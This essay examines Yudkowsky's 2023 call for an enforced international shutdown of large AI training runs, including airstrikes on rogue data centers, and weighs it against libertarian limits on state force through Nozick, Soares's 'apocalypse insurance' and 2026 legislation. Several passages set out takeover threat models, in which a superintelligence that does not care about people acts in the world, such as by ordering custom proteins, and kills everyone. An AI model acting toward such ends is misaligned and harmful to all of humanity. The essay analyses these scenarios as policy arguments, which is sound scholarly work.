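# The 2023 call for an enforced international AI shutdown, and whether extinction risk justifies an exception to libertarian limits on the state

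## What the 2023 op-ed asked for

On March 29, 2023, TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years. Yudkowsky asked governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to bomb data centers that defied the halt. He argued that continued work would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Because he had long called himself a libertarian who distrusts government, the op-ed also raised the question of whether a danger to everyone can justify coercion that libertarians otherwise reject.

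### The six-month pause

Two weeks before the op-ed, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Laboratories produce such a model in a large training run, a computation that uses thousands of specialized chips (GPUs) in data centers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then oversee. If the companies could not arrange the pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium," so even this milder proposal included state coercion as a fallback.

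Business Insider counted 1,125 signers in its early report, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, explained that it was not asking for a general ban on AI research or the withdrawal of systems already on the market.

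Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter calling for it. The letter was about AI that competes with humans at general tasks, and the dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control over civilization. Yudkowsky was concerned with what comes after that point, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. He also thought the problem needed much more time. He wrote that getting from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023 took more than sixty years, and that learning to make a superintelligence safe, in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, the work would take at least thirty years, sixty times as long as the proposed pause.

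### The demands

The TIME op-ed's central demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or their militaries. Including them serves a diplomatic purpose. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that it was not seeking an advantage. China would be unlikely to believe this if the American military kept training models. He said he might allow one exception, for AI trained only to work on biology and biotechnology, without internet text and not to the point where it could talk or plan, but he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

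Yudkowsky also wanted all the large GPU clusters shut down, along with the training runs under way on them. He called for a legal ceiling on how much computation anyone may use to train one AI system. The ceiling would have to fall over the years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, then after three years an unchanged ceiling would permit a system that would have needed eight times the legal amount when the law passed. Yudkowsky gave no starting figure for the ceiling and no test for when governments should lift the ban.

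The op-ed called for immediate multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and for states to track every GPU sold. Taken literally, the tracking rule would cover graphics cards in home gaming computers, though its target was plainly the large clusters.

The op-ed also called for enforcement against countries outside the agreement. If intelligence services learned that such a country was building a GPU cluster, the signatories should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A data center could therefore be a target even if its country had never signed the agreement and its owners had obeyed all of that country's laws.

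Critics pointed out that most treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the states that join them. In a March 31 note on the TIME piece, Yudkowsky agreed and called an alliance that strikes non-members "extraordinary." He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The precedent is only partial, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Yudkowsky wanted the policy to apply to nuclear powers too. He reasoned that a plan requiring every country's consent fails if one refuses, but a coalition prepared to act without Russia, for example, might still keep everyone alive.

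### The sentence about nuclear war

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. This sentence set off a separate argument. *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, an article in the online magazine VICE, presented it as a call to threaten nuclear attack on countries that would not stop their research.

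Yudkowsky rejected that reading in the March 31 note. He meant the risk that the other side might retaliate after a conventional airstrike. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, and he wrote that the taboo against using them first still made sense to him. The TIME piece supports him on this point, since it never recommends a nuclear strike.

Yudkowsky did not withdraw his ranking of the two disasters in the correction, however, and he added an example starker than the original sentence. In the example, Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that large training runs might annihilate humanity, and Russia starts to build a GPU farm. He argued that the allies would not think it in their interest to let Russia finish, even if they knew for certain that Russia would answer a strike with nuclear weapons. The op-ed had mentioned only "some risk". He wanted the allies to announce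 their position well in advance, so that Russia would not build thinking they were bluffing, and he blamed a lack of such clarity for both world wars. This part of the argument would hold even if the allies were wrong about AI, because it depends on what they believe and how they would act on it.

VICE also objected that an airstrike by China or the United States on the other's soil would start a war between them. The clarification does not weaken this objection. Yudkowsky accepted the danger and held that the alternative was worse.

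### The first public reaction

Within a day, the op-ed came up at the White House press briefing of March 30. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter who raised it as its own correspondent Peter Doocy. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signers of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, referred to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued the previous October. Doocy then quoted an expert from Yudkowsky's institute as predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die," and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter, after which Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?"

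Jean-Pierre did not say. Over three answers she used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times, said the government took the matter very seriously, and thanked Doocy for the drama. Asher (2023) reported the exchange for the British newspaper *The Independent* in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. The exchange covered the op-ed's prediction but not the policy it proposed, which was the part a government would have had to decide on. Nobody mentioned airstrikes, chip tracking or countries outside a treaty.

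Yudkowsky has kept making the case. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A year later, in an anniversary post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled that a member of Congress had held the book up in the chamber. Attacks on data centers have meanwhile begun, though there is no ban to enforce. In *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, Hall (2026) described them as a new front in war and cited cases in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine.

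### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky was writing for a general audience and did not number his premises. Put in order, the argument of the TIME piece and the notes that followed it runs roughly like this:

1. If laboratories carry on, one of them will sooner or later build a superintelligence, perhaps without noticing which threshold it has crossed.
2. A superintelligence built under anything like present conditions will most likely kill everyone.
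3. Nobody is on course to make one safe in time, and a failure on the first real attempt leaves no one alive to try again.
4. Companies and countries will not stop on their own, because each expects the others to continue.
5. A worldwide ban backed by force would give humanity a real chance of survival.
6. The death of everyone is worse than what enforcement might cost, including a war between states and some risk of nuclear exchange.
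7. When the alternative is that bad, states may use force even against people and countries that agreed to no ban and attacked no one.

The 2023 op-ed called on states to ban large training runs everywhere, for as long as necessary, and to enforce the ban by military means where nothing else works.

Yudkowsky relied heavily on comparisons to argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He likened people facing one to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also described how an AI might act outside the computer. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, so an AI on the internet could start building organisms. The comparisons make it plausible that humans would lose to a far more capable opponent, but they do not show that the AI would be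 an opponent. His argument for that rested on ignorance. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people or can read what goes on inside one, and that an AI that did not care would have its own uses for the atoms people are made of. He gave no numerical probability in the op-ed, writing instead that extinction was "the obvious thing that would happen."

He gave more concrete evidence that the field was unprepared. OpenAI openly intended to have a future AI do the work of alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), and by his account DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had no plan. He wrote that the field would close the next day if anyone held it to the engineering standards for an ordinary road bridge. He also reported that many researchers expected catastrophe but kept working because others would go on if they resigned. He asked the rest of humanity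 to solve this collective action problem for them, and the need to solve such problems is a familiar argument for having a state.

He said much less about whether the ban would work. He wrote that there was a chance, but added in the TIME notes that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He was unusually frank about the harm the ban could cause. On March 30, he wrote that anyone who advocates an effective treaty should admit that it may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He invited critics to argue that his treaty did not justify that harm, and objected only to those who treated his frankness as incitement to violence.

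He never directly defended the last premise, about what states may do. Many readers will pass over it because they already assume that governments may do harsh things to prevent much worse ones, but libertarians do not assume this.

### Libertarian rights and the catastrophe exception

A libertarian holds that force, including state force, is justified only within narrow limits, chiefly to protect persons and property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, others may compel a person to refrain from infringing anyone's liberty, but not to serve the good of society. Libertarians also tend to judge laws by the same moral standard as any other threat of force. On that view, a government that closes a data center needs the same kind of justification as a neighbor who walks in and cuts the power, and a legislative vote does not provide it.

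Libertarians hold this position for different reasons. Some argue from good consequences, mostly economic ones, and they can weigh extinction like any other harm. The difficulty is greater for those who start from natural rights. The best known of them, the American philosopher Robert Nozick, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a minimal state, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and to enforcing contracts. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of crossing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a killer who is about to murder three people. If the only way to prevent the murders is to kill an innocent fourth person, the side constraint forbids that too, even though two more people die as a result. Nozick's reason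 was that each of the four has only one life to lead. They are not parts of a larger being that could lose one part to save three others, so killing the fourth person uses that person for the sake of the rest.

For someone who reasons this way, Yudkowsky's comparison of harms does not by itself show that anyone may kill a night guard at a foreign data center, even if billions of people would otherwise die.

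In a footnote, Nozick raised the question of whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror," but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. He never said what would count as such a horror, or what rules would apply if one threatened.

He left open the catastrophe exception, the claim that rights that normally forbid an act give way when respecting them would bring disaster. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, sets out the choices for a believer in natural rights. If rights are absolute, crossing the boundary they mark around a person is permissible only with that person's consent. If they are what Warren calls bounded absolute rights, they hold everywhere except in a few kinds of case, including imminent catastrophe. Warren's example is a Professor Evil whose machine will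 destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether such cases call for an exception. Warren suspects that ordinary self-defense mostly accounts for what is permissible in such cases, since it allows killing a mad scientist to save the world but not torturing an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demand it.

Yudkowsky's proposal involves both kinds of people. Engineers who assemble a rogue data center resemble the scientist if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, although most of them would not know they were threatening anybody. The residents of a city destroyed in a nuclear reprisal resemble the child, because they built nothing. Another government would have launched the missile, but the allies would have struck the data center knowing that it might. Extinction surely counts as a catastrophe on any reading of Nozick's phrase. It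 is harder to say whether it is imminent, because Yudkowsky himself says nobody can calculate in advance which training run would cause it.

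## Why a writer who distrusted government asked for state force

In a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, the online debate journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist," meaning a supporter of the minimal state. He based this view on what governments had actually done rather than on natural rights, and he explained what would change his mind.

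### Ninety percent of bright ideas

The essay was a reply to the science writer Michael Shermer. Yudkowsky read Shermer as arguing that differences in traits such as IQ are about half genetic and half environmental, that Soviet planners were therefore half right about human nature, and that libertarianism was the sensible path between liberalism and conservatism. Yudkowsky asked whether he or Shermer would switch sides if the genetic share turned out to be 90 percent, or 10 percent. He thought neither would, so the figure could hardly be the reason for their politics.

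He took the question from a technique called "Is that your true rejection?", used by rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong that studies reasoning. Before resting a conclusion on some point, you ask whether you would keep the conclusion if an opponent decisively refuted that point. If you would, the point was never your reason, and it is unfair to make anyone work to refute it. You then look for the belief whose loss would change your conclusion.

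Yudkowsky then applied the test to himself. He wrote that his views depended mainly on how likely he thought government interventions were to do more harm than good. His example of a bright idea was government mortgage guarantees, meant to let more people own houses. He believed that 90 percent of the time somebody botches such an idea or it has side effects nobody considered, and that most of the time it does net harm. He would not be a libertarian in a world of honest politicians, caring bureaucrats and less irrational voters, where more government visibly made people richer and happier. Proof that he already lived in that world would "genuinely rip the heart out of my libertarianism," though he found the idea hard to reconcile with the news and history books.

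Yudkowsky's 90 percent figure is an impression, for which he cited no survey of policies, only a few examples: a government that banned marijuana while allowing tobacco, subsidized ethanol made from corn, and turned patents into "a form of legalized bludgeoning." One reader from a heavily regulated business had the opposite impression, that about 90 percent of the zoning and technical rules for urban housing worked all the time. But Yudkowsky's reasoning requires only that the figure be high.

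If Yudkowsky were convinced that a particular state action would do far more good than harm, he would have little objection left, since he objected mostly because he expected it to do more harm. Nozick would still have had to ask whether the action violated the rights of someone who had done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky's 2011 position includes no absolute right of that kind, only a strong presumption against state action, which high enough stakes can override.

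The 90 percent figure gives a rough idea of how high the bar for intervention is. On a harsh reading, nine interventions in ten do net harm and one does good, so intervention is worthwhile on average only if a success does more than nine times as much good as a failure does harm. Mortgage guarantees would probably fail this test, because a few more homeowners are not worth nine times the harm of a housing bust. A ban with a one-in-ten chance of saving everyone alive could pass, even if it otherwise proved wasteful, oppressive and in places lethal. The test is even easier to pass on Yudkowsky's premises, because if everyone dies without a ban, a botched one mostly takes from people what they were about to lose anyway. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would reach a different answer, because a botched ban would then take a great deal from people who had been in little danger.

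The essay closes with research on this willingness to weigh one thing against another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave subjects the case of a hospital administrator who has a million dollars and must spend it either on a kidney for a six-year-old or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Most subjects, liberal or conservative, wanted to punish an administrator who even thought about the choice. Self-described libertarians did not get angry. Yudkowsky offered this as a clue to what makes people libertarian. It describes him too, since in his op-ed he publicly compared nuclear war with extinction and judged extinction worse.

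### A danger nobody can move away from

He had written that his libertarianism rested "chiefly" on the record of governments, which leaves room for something else. Consent appears to be part of it. In Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he gave a general rule for deciding who should deal with a dangerous product:

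- If it endangers only customers who know what they are getting into, the matter is "by strong default" between them and the company.
- If it might kill someone standing near the customer, as cigarette smoke might, it is a regional matter. Cities and countries can try different laws, and people can decide where to live.
- If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for international negotiations and treaties.

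Superintelligence falls into the last category. Yudkowsky argued that if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the AI that kills everyone, including people who live in cities without data centers or hide in the woods.

A person is less able to avoid the harm at each successive level. A customer can decline and a bystander can move, but nobody can leave the planet. Economists call harm to people who did not agree to bear it an externality, and Yudkowsky's rule in effect assigns each externality to the smallest authority that can contain it. The rule still starts from private choice, so he can favor both legal marijuana and a worldwide ban on superintelligence without contradicting himself. His rule settles only who should decide, whereas Nate Soares has drawn a stronger conclusion from the same lack of consent, that libertarian rights already forbid risking everyone's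 lives to build superintelligence.

The rule therefore does not fully justify the op-ed's request that governments be ready to strike a country outside any treaty. Calling a danger a matter for negotiation does not settle what anyone may do when negotiation fails. Yudkowsky justifies force in that case by the size of the danger, so his argument again depends mostly on the comparison of harms.

The rule also doesn't specify how large or how probable a distant harm must be before local authorities lose their say. Coal plants and some biological research can kill people on the other side of the planet too. Yudkowsky discusses coal, but to explain why he rejects partial measures on AI. He wrote that one fewer coal plant means slightly less warming, whereas shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not reduce the casualties by 5 percent, because everyone would still die, a little later.

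A worldwide law also removes a safeguard that someone with Yudkowsky's view of government should value. When countries have different laws, people can leave a bad one, and everybody can see which laws work. A single worldwide law makes both impossible, which should alarm someone who expects nine in ten bright ideas to go wrong. Yudkowsky's premises do support the reply that a country trying the alternative would kill everyone, including people elsewhere. But that reply depends on the premises being right, and the lost safeguard would have helped people find out if they were wrong.

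### The last resort

Yudkowsky came to support a ban late and reluctantly. In his March 2023 notes on the op-ed, he called it "horrible" and a last resort, and said he had spent twenty years trying to make sure humanity had other options. His main reason for holding back, more than distaste, was that he did not expect governments to adopt a ban and so did not consider it a real option. When an interviewer asked him soon afterwards why he had then written the op-ed, he said he had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the idea had no popular support, and that it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try to say what ought to be done.

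An argument from last resort requires showing that doing nothing is fatal and that everything else is less likely to work, not that the proposed measure will probably work. The writer's low opinion of government therefore does not defeat his case for state force. A patient with a fatal disease may accept an operation that a healthy person would refuse from the same surgeon. The surgeon's record still matters, but less than the diagnosis and the lack of anyone better.

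Critics doubt Yudkowsky's account of the danger, and they can name alternatives to a shutdown, including liability law, insurance and more safety research. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answers most such proposals by arguing that only a rule effective everywhere would change the outcome. He wrote that if the head of Google DeepMind resolved to stop, Google would fire and replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its unused chips. These are good reasons to think that stopping one company at a time would fail, but they are weaker objections to measures that would change every company's incentive to continue. A few months of delay may also be worthwhile, as one reader of the essay objected, if governments or researchers use the time well, and Yudkowsky would need to show that they would not.

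Demanding a ban that one does not expect governments to adopt also seems odd, because the demand saves no one if they never adopt it, and a weaker one might at least get a hearing. Yudkowsky's earlier work on institutions suggests a reason to make it anyway. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* treats venture capitalists and startups as a simpler version of voters and politicians. An investor backs a young company partly on a guess about what later investors will back, so a good company can go unfunded because each investor expects the others to pass. Voters can drop a policy they would like for the same reason. Where that is the obstacle, someone who publicly calls for the policy may find that it has more support than everyone supposed.

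By 2026, Yudkowsky seems to have lost most of the resignation he expressed in 2023. He and his colleagues noted in their anniversary post that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon had praised the book. In the 2026 essay, he wrote that, judging by surveys, most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea. Near the end he wrote "Let's save everyone!" and added that he meant Sam Altman too.

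### Orwell, Heinlein and the gun behind the law

The 2026 essay opens with a line by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that Yudkowsky read as a child and never forgot. O'Rourke wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. If you refuse to pay, you get a fine; if you refuse to pay the fine, you go to jail; and if you try to escape, a guard shoots you. Yudkowsky at first drew the libertarian lesson that government is violence, though perhaps sometimes rightful violence. He now emphasizes the difference between lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, and every other kind. He still holds that a law rests on force and that anyone who proposes one should admit it.

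In 2023 he credited this rule to George Orwell, on the left, and the science-fiction novelist Robert Heinlein, on the right. Orwell regarded euphemism as a tool of totalitarian governments. If official language hides the mass graves, a brutal policy can win public support without anyone having to justify the deaths. Heinlein thought it beneath citizens' dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend them with guns. In his view, anyone who eats meat should be willing to visit a farm and try killing a chicken.

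So the op-ed used the word "airstrike" where a diplomat might have written about robust enforcement. In 2026, Yudkowsky also gave practical reasons for being explicit. Some treaties are not really enforced, and he wanted readers to understand that this one would have to be. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would say he had overlooked the need for it.

Libertarians often complain that advocates of regulation conceal its reliance on the threat of force. That complaint does not apply to Yudkowsky, who is open about the force his ban would require. His frankness makes the ban easier to debate, but it isn't evidence for or against the ban, since a writer can describe a bad policy honestly.

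Yudkowsky's view of force may make the case for a ban harder to win. He wrote in 2023 that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, a view he attributed to Heinlein's influence. He thought Orwell would care more about how many people actually died or became poor, and he granted that Orwell had a point. If Heinlein is right, a ban that everybody obeys is still open to much of the same moral objection as the bombing it threatens. By 2026 Yudkowsky's emphasis had moved toward Orwell's view. He hoped for a law that would involve little actual force because people would foresee it and avoid it. He wrote that those who resented the ban would be sad and angry, "but they'll survive."

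### Relying on the governments he distrusted

A libertarian would probably object first that governments would mishandle the ban. Yudkowsky estimated in 2011 that governments spoil about nine bright ideas in ten. Here they would have to write the ban, negotiate it with their rivals, track the world's advanced chips and lower the compute ceiling as methods improved, perhaps for decades.

Yudkowsky remains as critical of government in other fields. In medicine, he cites the intravenous food given to infants who cannot eat. The usual American formula contained soybean oil. In one comparison, 37 percent of the infants who received it died or needed a liver transplant, against 9 percent of those who received fish oil. In 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could provide the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Yudkowsky wrote of a growing heap of dead babies and called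 American health care "a vast, ill-conceived machine that is broken and also on fire." In 2023 he wrote that the rules that let residents block new building nearby are wrong, and in 2026 he listed high rents among the harms an unjust but predictable law can do.

Libertarians have used his account of such failures. Mises Wire's *Moloch in the Regulatory State*, an article from a free-market institute, borrows his term "Moloch" for situations in which nearly everyone would prefer a better world but nobody can safely move there alone. Sometimes the person who decides does not bear the consequences, as when a regulator makes a rule that harms patients. Sometimes a person who knows the crucial fact cannot get others to believe it. And some systems are broken in so many places that no single actor can repair them.

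By this analysis, a ban on superintelligence is easier to defend than the rules on infant formula. A drug regulator survives mistakes that kill patients, but a minister who allowed a superintelligence would die with everyone else, and one who believed this would have every reason to be careful. The problem of knowledge remains, because officials would depend on the laboratories for much of what they knew about new systems. The AI race is a system that no one can repair alone, and the obvious remedy is an agreement that stops every company at once. Yudkowsky can therefore use the same theory to condemn most regulation and to recommend this ban, though the theory does not show that a government would carry out the ban well.

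A defender could add that the infant formula rules failed by forbidding too much. An agency that stops things by reflex does great damage in medicine, where delay kills patients. Such an agency might do rather well against superintelligence, if a false alarm would delay progress by some years and a missed danger would kill everyone. Governments would also have less to do under the ban than it may seem, because they would not have to build or manage the dangerous technology. MIRI (2025), Yudkowsky's institute, considered a single AI project under tight international control, with all other development banned, and concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome" was that everyone would die. In 2011 Yudkowsky had written that the thought of the American government re-engineering human brains made him want to run screaming into the night. His proposal would keep that government from owning a superintelligence,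 which he can hardly want it to have.

However, Yudkowsky's own leading example of government failure, the ban on marijuana, counts against this defense. For decades the ban failed to stop people from smoking marijuana, while tobacco, which kills far more people, stayed legal. A state can therefore fail to enforce a ban, and it can also ban the wrong thing. An AI shutdown may be able to avoid the enforcement problem, since chips are much harder to make than marijuana is to grow, and Yudkowsky points to the treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether the state bans the right thing still depends on legislators.

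In 2026 Yudkowsky reported that people proposing a national ban on new data centers had asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words had plausibly had any effect, and concluded that politicians are in some cases "a lot more sensible" than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe decades earlier.

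He did not name the bill, but his description fits the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards of their own. If this is the bill he meant, legislators listened to a sound point about an international problem and acted on it, which Yudkowsky probably would not have predicted in 2011.

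Still, this is one episode, and the bill is some way from what he wanted. Its moratorium would last until safeguards ensured that AI was safe, workers shared in the gains, electricity prices did not rise, and communities and the environment were not harmed. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, led with workers, consumers and the environment. Existing data centers could continue training AI. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, also judged the bill unlikely to advance in that Congress. The failures that Yudkowsky listed in 2011 were mostly ones that appear after a law passes, such as those of mortgage guarantees, which also sound sensible as a proposal. His remark is also about the good sense of individual politicians, but by his own theory sensible people in a badly arranged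 system still produce bad results.

Many more legislators have since spoken about the danger itself. When Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat told a reporter, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The AI model Claude assigned the first grades, and Amram then checked those of nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The tally measures concern, whereas Yudkowsky's doubt was about what concerned politicians would do next.

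The most ambitious bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that September. Del Schlangen examined its text in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors had announced that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

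Yudkowsky might not mind the breadth. He wants governments to draw the line "sharply and conservatively," well short of the point where the danger begins. This line is certainly conservative, but it is not sharp. A developer who cannot tell which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence does not know how to obey, and Yudkowsky thinks law differs from banditry largely because people can avoid force by obeying.

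Some of the smaller proposals worry people who want regulation. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) described draft conditions for the private evaluators that the government would license to test AI systems. Some versions would license only for-profit organizations, or bar evaluators from hiring people who had recently left a leading laboratory. These terms might exclude METR and Apollo, two of the best-known independent groups that test for dangerous behavior. ethanelasky thought some bills could raise the probability of extinction. That possibility matters for the nine-to-one calculation, which seemed to favor a ban largely because a failed ban did not seem to increase the danger.

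In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, whose journal published the 2011 essay, expected members of the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules. Any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hoped this would produce modest legislation, which Yudkowsky would see as one more failure.

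His remark about sensible politicians therefore does not fully answer the objection from 2011. The last-resort argument is stronger, but only for someone who shares his estimate of the danger. A reader who thinks extinction is nearly certain can accept every criticism of these bills and still want a ban, because even a clumsy law could hardly make things much worse. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent has far more to lose from such a law, and has good reason to ask Yudkowsky why this one would not end up like the other nine.

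## The view that libertarian rights already forbid the risk

Yudkowsky used people's lack of consent to decide who should handle a danger, while Nate Soares, his co-author, used it to argue that libertarians need no exception for catastrophes. In a November 2023 essay on "apocalypse insurance," Soares reasoned that building a superintelligence puts everyone at risk of death, and that almost nobody has agreed to bear that risk. He concluded that the developers are already violating rights that libertarians defend, so stopping them is as consistent with libertarian principles as stopping a thief.

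If Soares is right, the last premise of Yudkowsky's argument becomes much easier to accept. Yudkowsky asked states to use force against people who had attacked no one, but Soares would answer that gambling with everyone's lives is close to attacking them.

### From lead dust to apocalypse insurance

Soares started from the old saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. A libertarian can object to being punched without making an exception to his principles. Pollution is a harder case. If a neighbor's factory fills the air with lead dust that endangers your child, you could hire mercenaries to close it, but the neighbor could hire mercenaries too. A common libertarian answer is to "internalize the externalities" by charging the neighbor for the damage. If the charge is high enough, the neighbor will switch to another metal or contain the dust without a ban. Soares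 accepted that many small harms are not worth billing, because the bureaucracy would cost too much and discourage useful work.

Making people pay for the damage they cause fails when they can't afford it, which is partly why liability insurance exists. In Soares's example, a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of doing damage worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of his wealth into a pool, the pool can cover one such accident, the expected number. An actual insurer would charge more, since there would be two or more accidents about a quarter of the time. Someone who takes the same risk uninsured keeps the gains if it goes well and leaves other people with the losses if it doesn't. Soares called this "theft with extra steps" and thought a free market depends on preventing it as much as on preventing ordinary theft.

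When Soares made his case in person, people regularly told him that any insurer would sell Alice a cheap policy against destroying the world, because nobody would be left to make a claim. He replied that a developer who wants to risk killing you should pay you beforehand, enough that you would rather have the money and the risk than neither, and should do the same for everyone else on Earth. He compared this to air travel. Planes that fly over your house have a tiny chance of crashing into it, and a strict libertarian might charge for that risk, which would encourage people to build safer planes. If the risk is small and the profits are large, both sides can benefit.

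One commenter objected that a scheme that pays in advance isn't insurance. That is true, and "buying consent" would be a more accurate name. For most libertarians, consent can make even a very dangerous activity permissible, as it does for a test pilot. AI developers don't have the consent of the people they endanger. Soares thought the risk was so large, and fell on so many people, that developers should stop until they could pay for it.

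### Why he still turned to states

Soares would have preferred to see this enforced without violence. In his ideal world, people would refuse to trade with a developer that had not insured against its risks, as they might with a known thief. Premiums would rise with the chance that the developer would destroy the world, and developers could borrow against their future success to pay them.

He doubted that anyone could organize such a boycott in today's world. A boycott also deters only a developer who will need to trade afterwards. A developer who lost control of a superintelligence would be dead, and one who controlled it might not need customers or suppliers.

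But states do exist, and Soares pointed out that alliances between them have had some success with nuclear weapons. So he asked for a worldwide shutdown, enforced by states, until people understood what they were doing or had enhanced human abilities enough to do the job properly. He did not expect this to work either. He had spent years on technical research partly because he had little faith in government intervention, and turned to governments after that research made too little progress.

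This is a last-resort argument like Yudkowsky's, but Soares can claim more libertarian support for it. Even a minimal state may stop force and theft. If imposing an uncompensated risk of death on everyone is theft, then a government that closes a dangerous data center on its own territory is doing the job minarchists assign to it.

### What the bill would come to

A commenter tried to put a price on the risk, which Soares had not done. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 percent, though how to arrive at such a number is disputed. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output of about $100 trillion, or $2,000 trillion, so a 0.38 percent chance of losing it amounts to an expected loss of $7.6 trillion. If AI companies paid that in 77 equal yearly installments, they would together owe roughly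 $100 billion a year.

The same method gives much larger bills at higher probabilities. The last column divides the yearly sum equally among eight billion people.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Total bill | Yearly bill | Yearly payment to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $7.6 trillion | $99 billion | $12 |
| 5% | $100 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $162 |
| 10% | $200 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $325 |

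An industry with very rich backers might be able to pay $99 billion a year. If the risk were put at 10 percent, it would owe 26 times as much, which is several times the yearly sales of the largest companies in the world. Apocalypse insurance would therefore be a heavy tax at the lower estimate of the risk and effectively a ban at the higher one. Soares doesn't have to ask for a catastrophe exception, but his proposal still depends on how probable the catastrophe is.

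Even these bills are probably too low because, as the commenter noted, the calculation leaves out the value of human life. It values the whole world at $250,000 per person. At $10 million a life, which is close to the figures American regulators use, the companies would owe almost $4 trillion a year even at 0.38 percent. Paying in installments also favors the companies. If an AI killed everyone in the tenth year, the victims would have received only ten of the 77 payments. To pay in advance, a developer would have to hand over the whole sum before the dangerous training run, and at 10 percent that is two years of the world's output.

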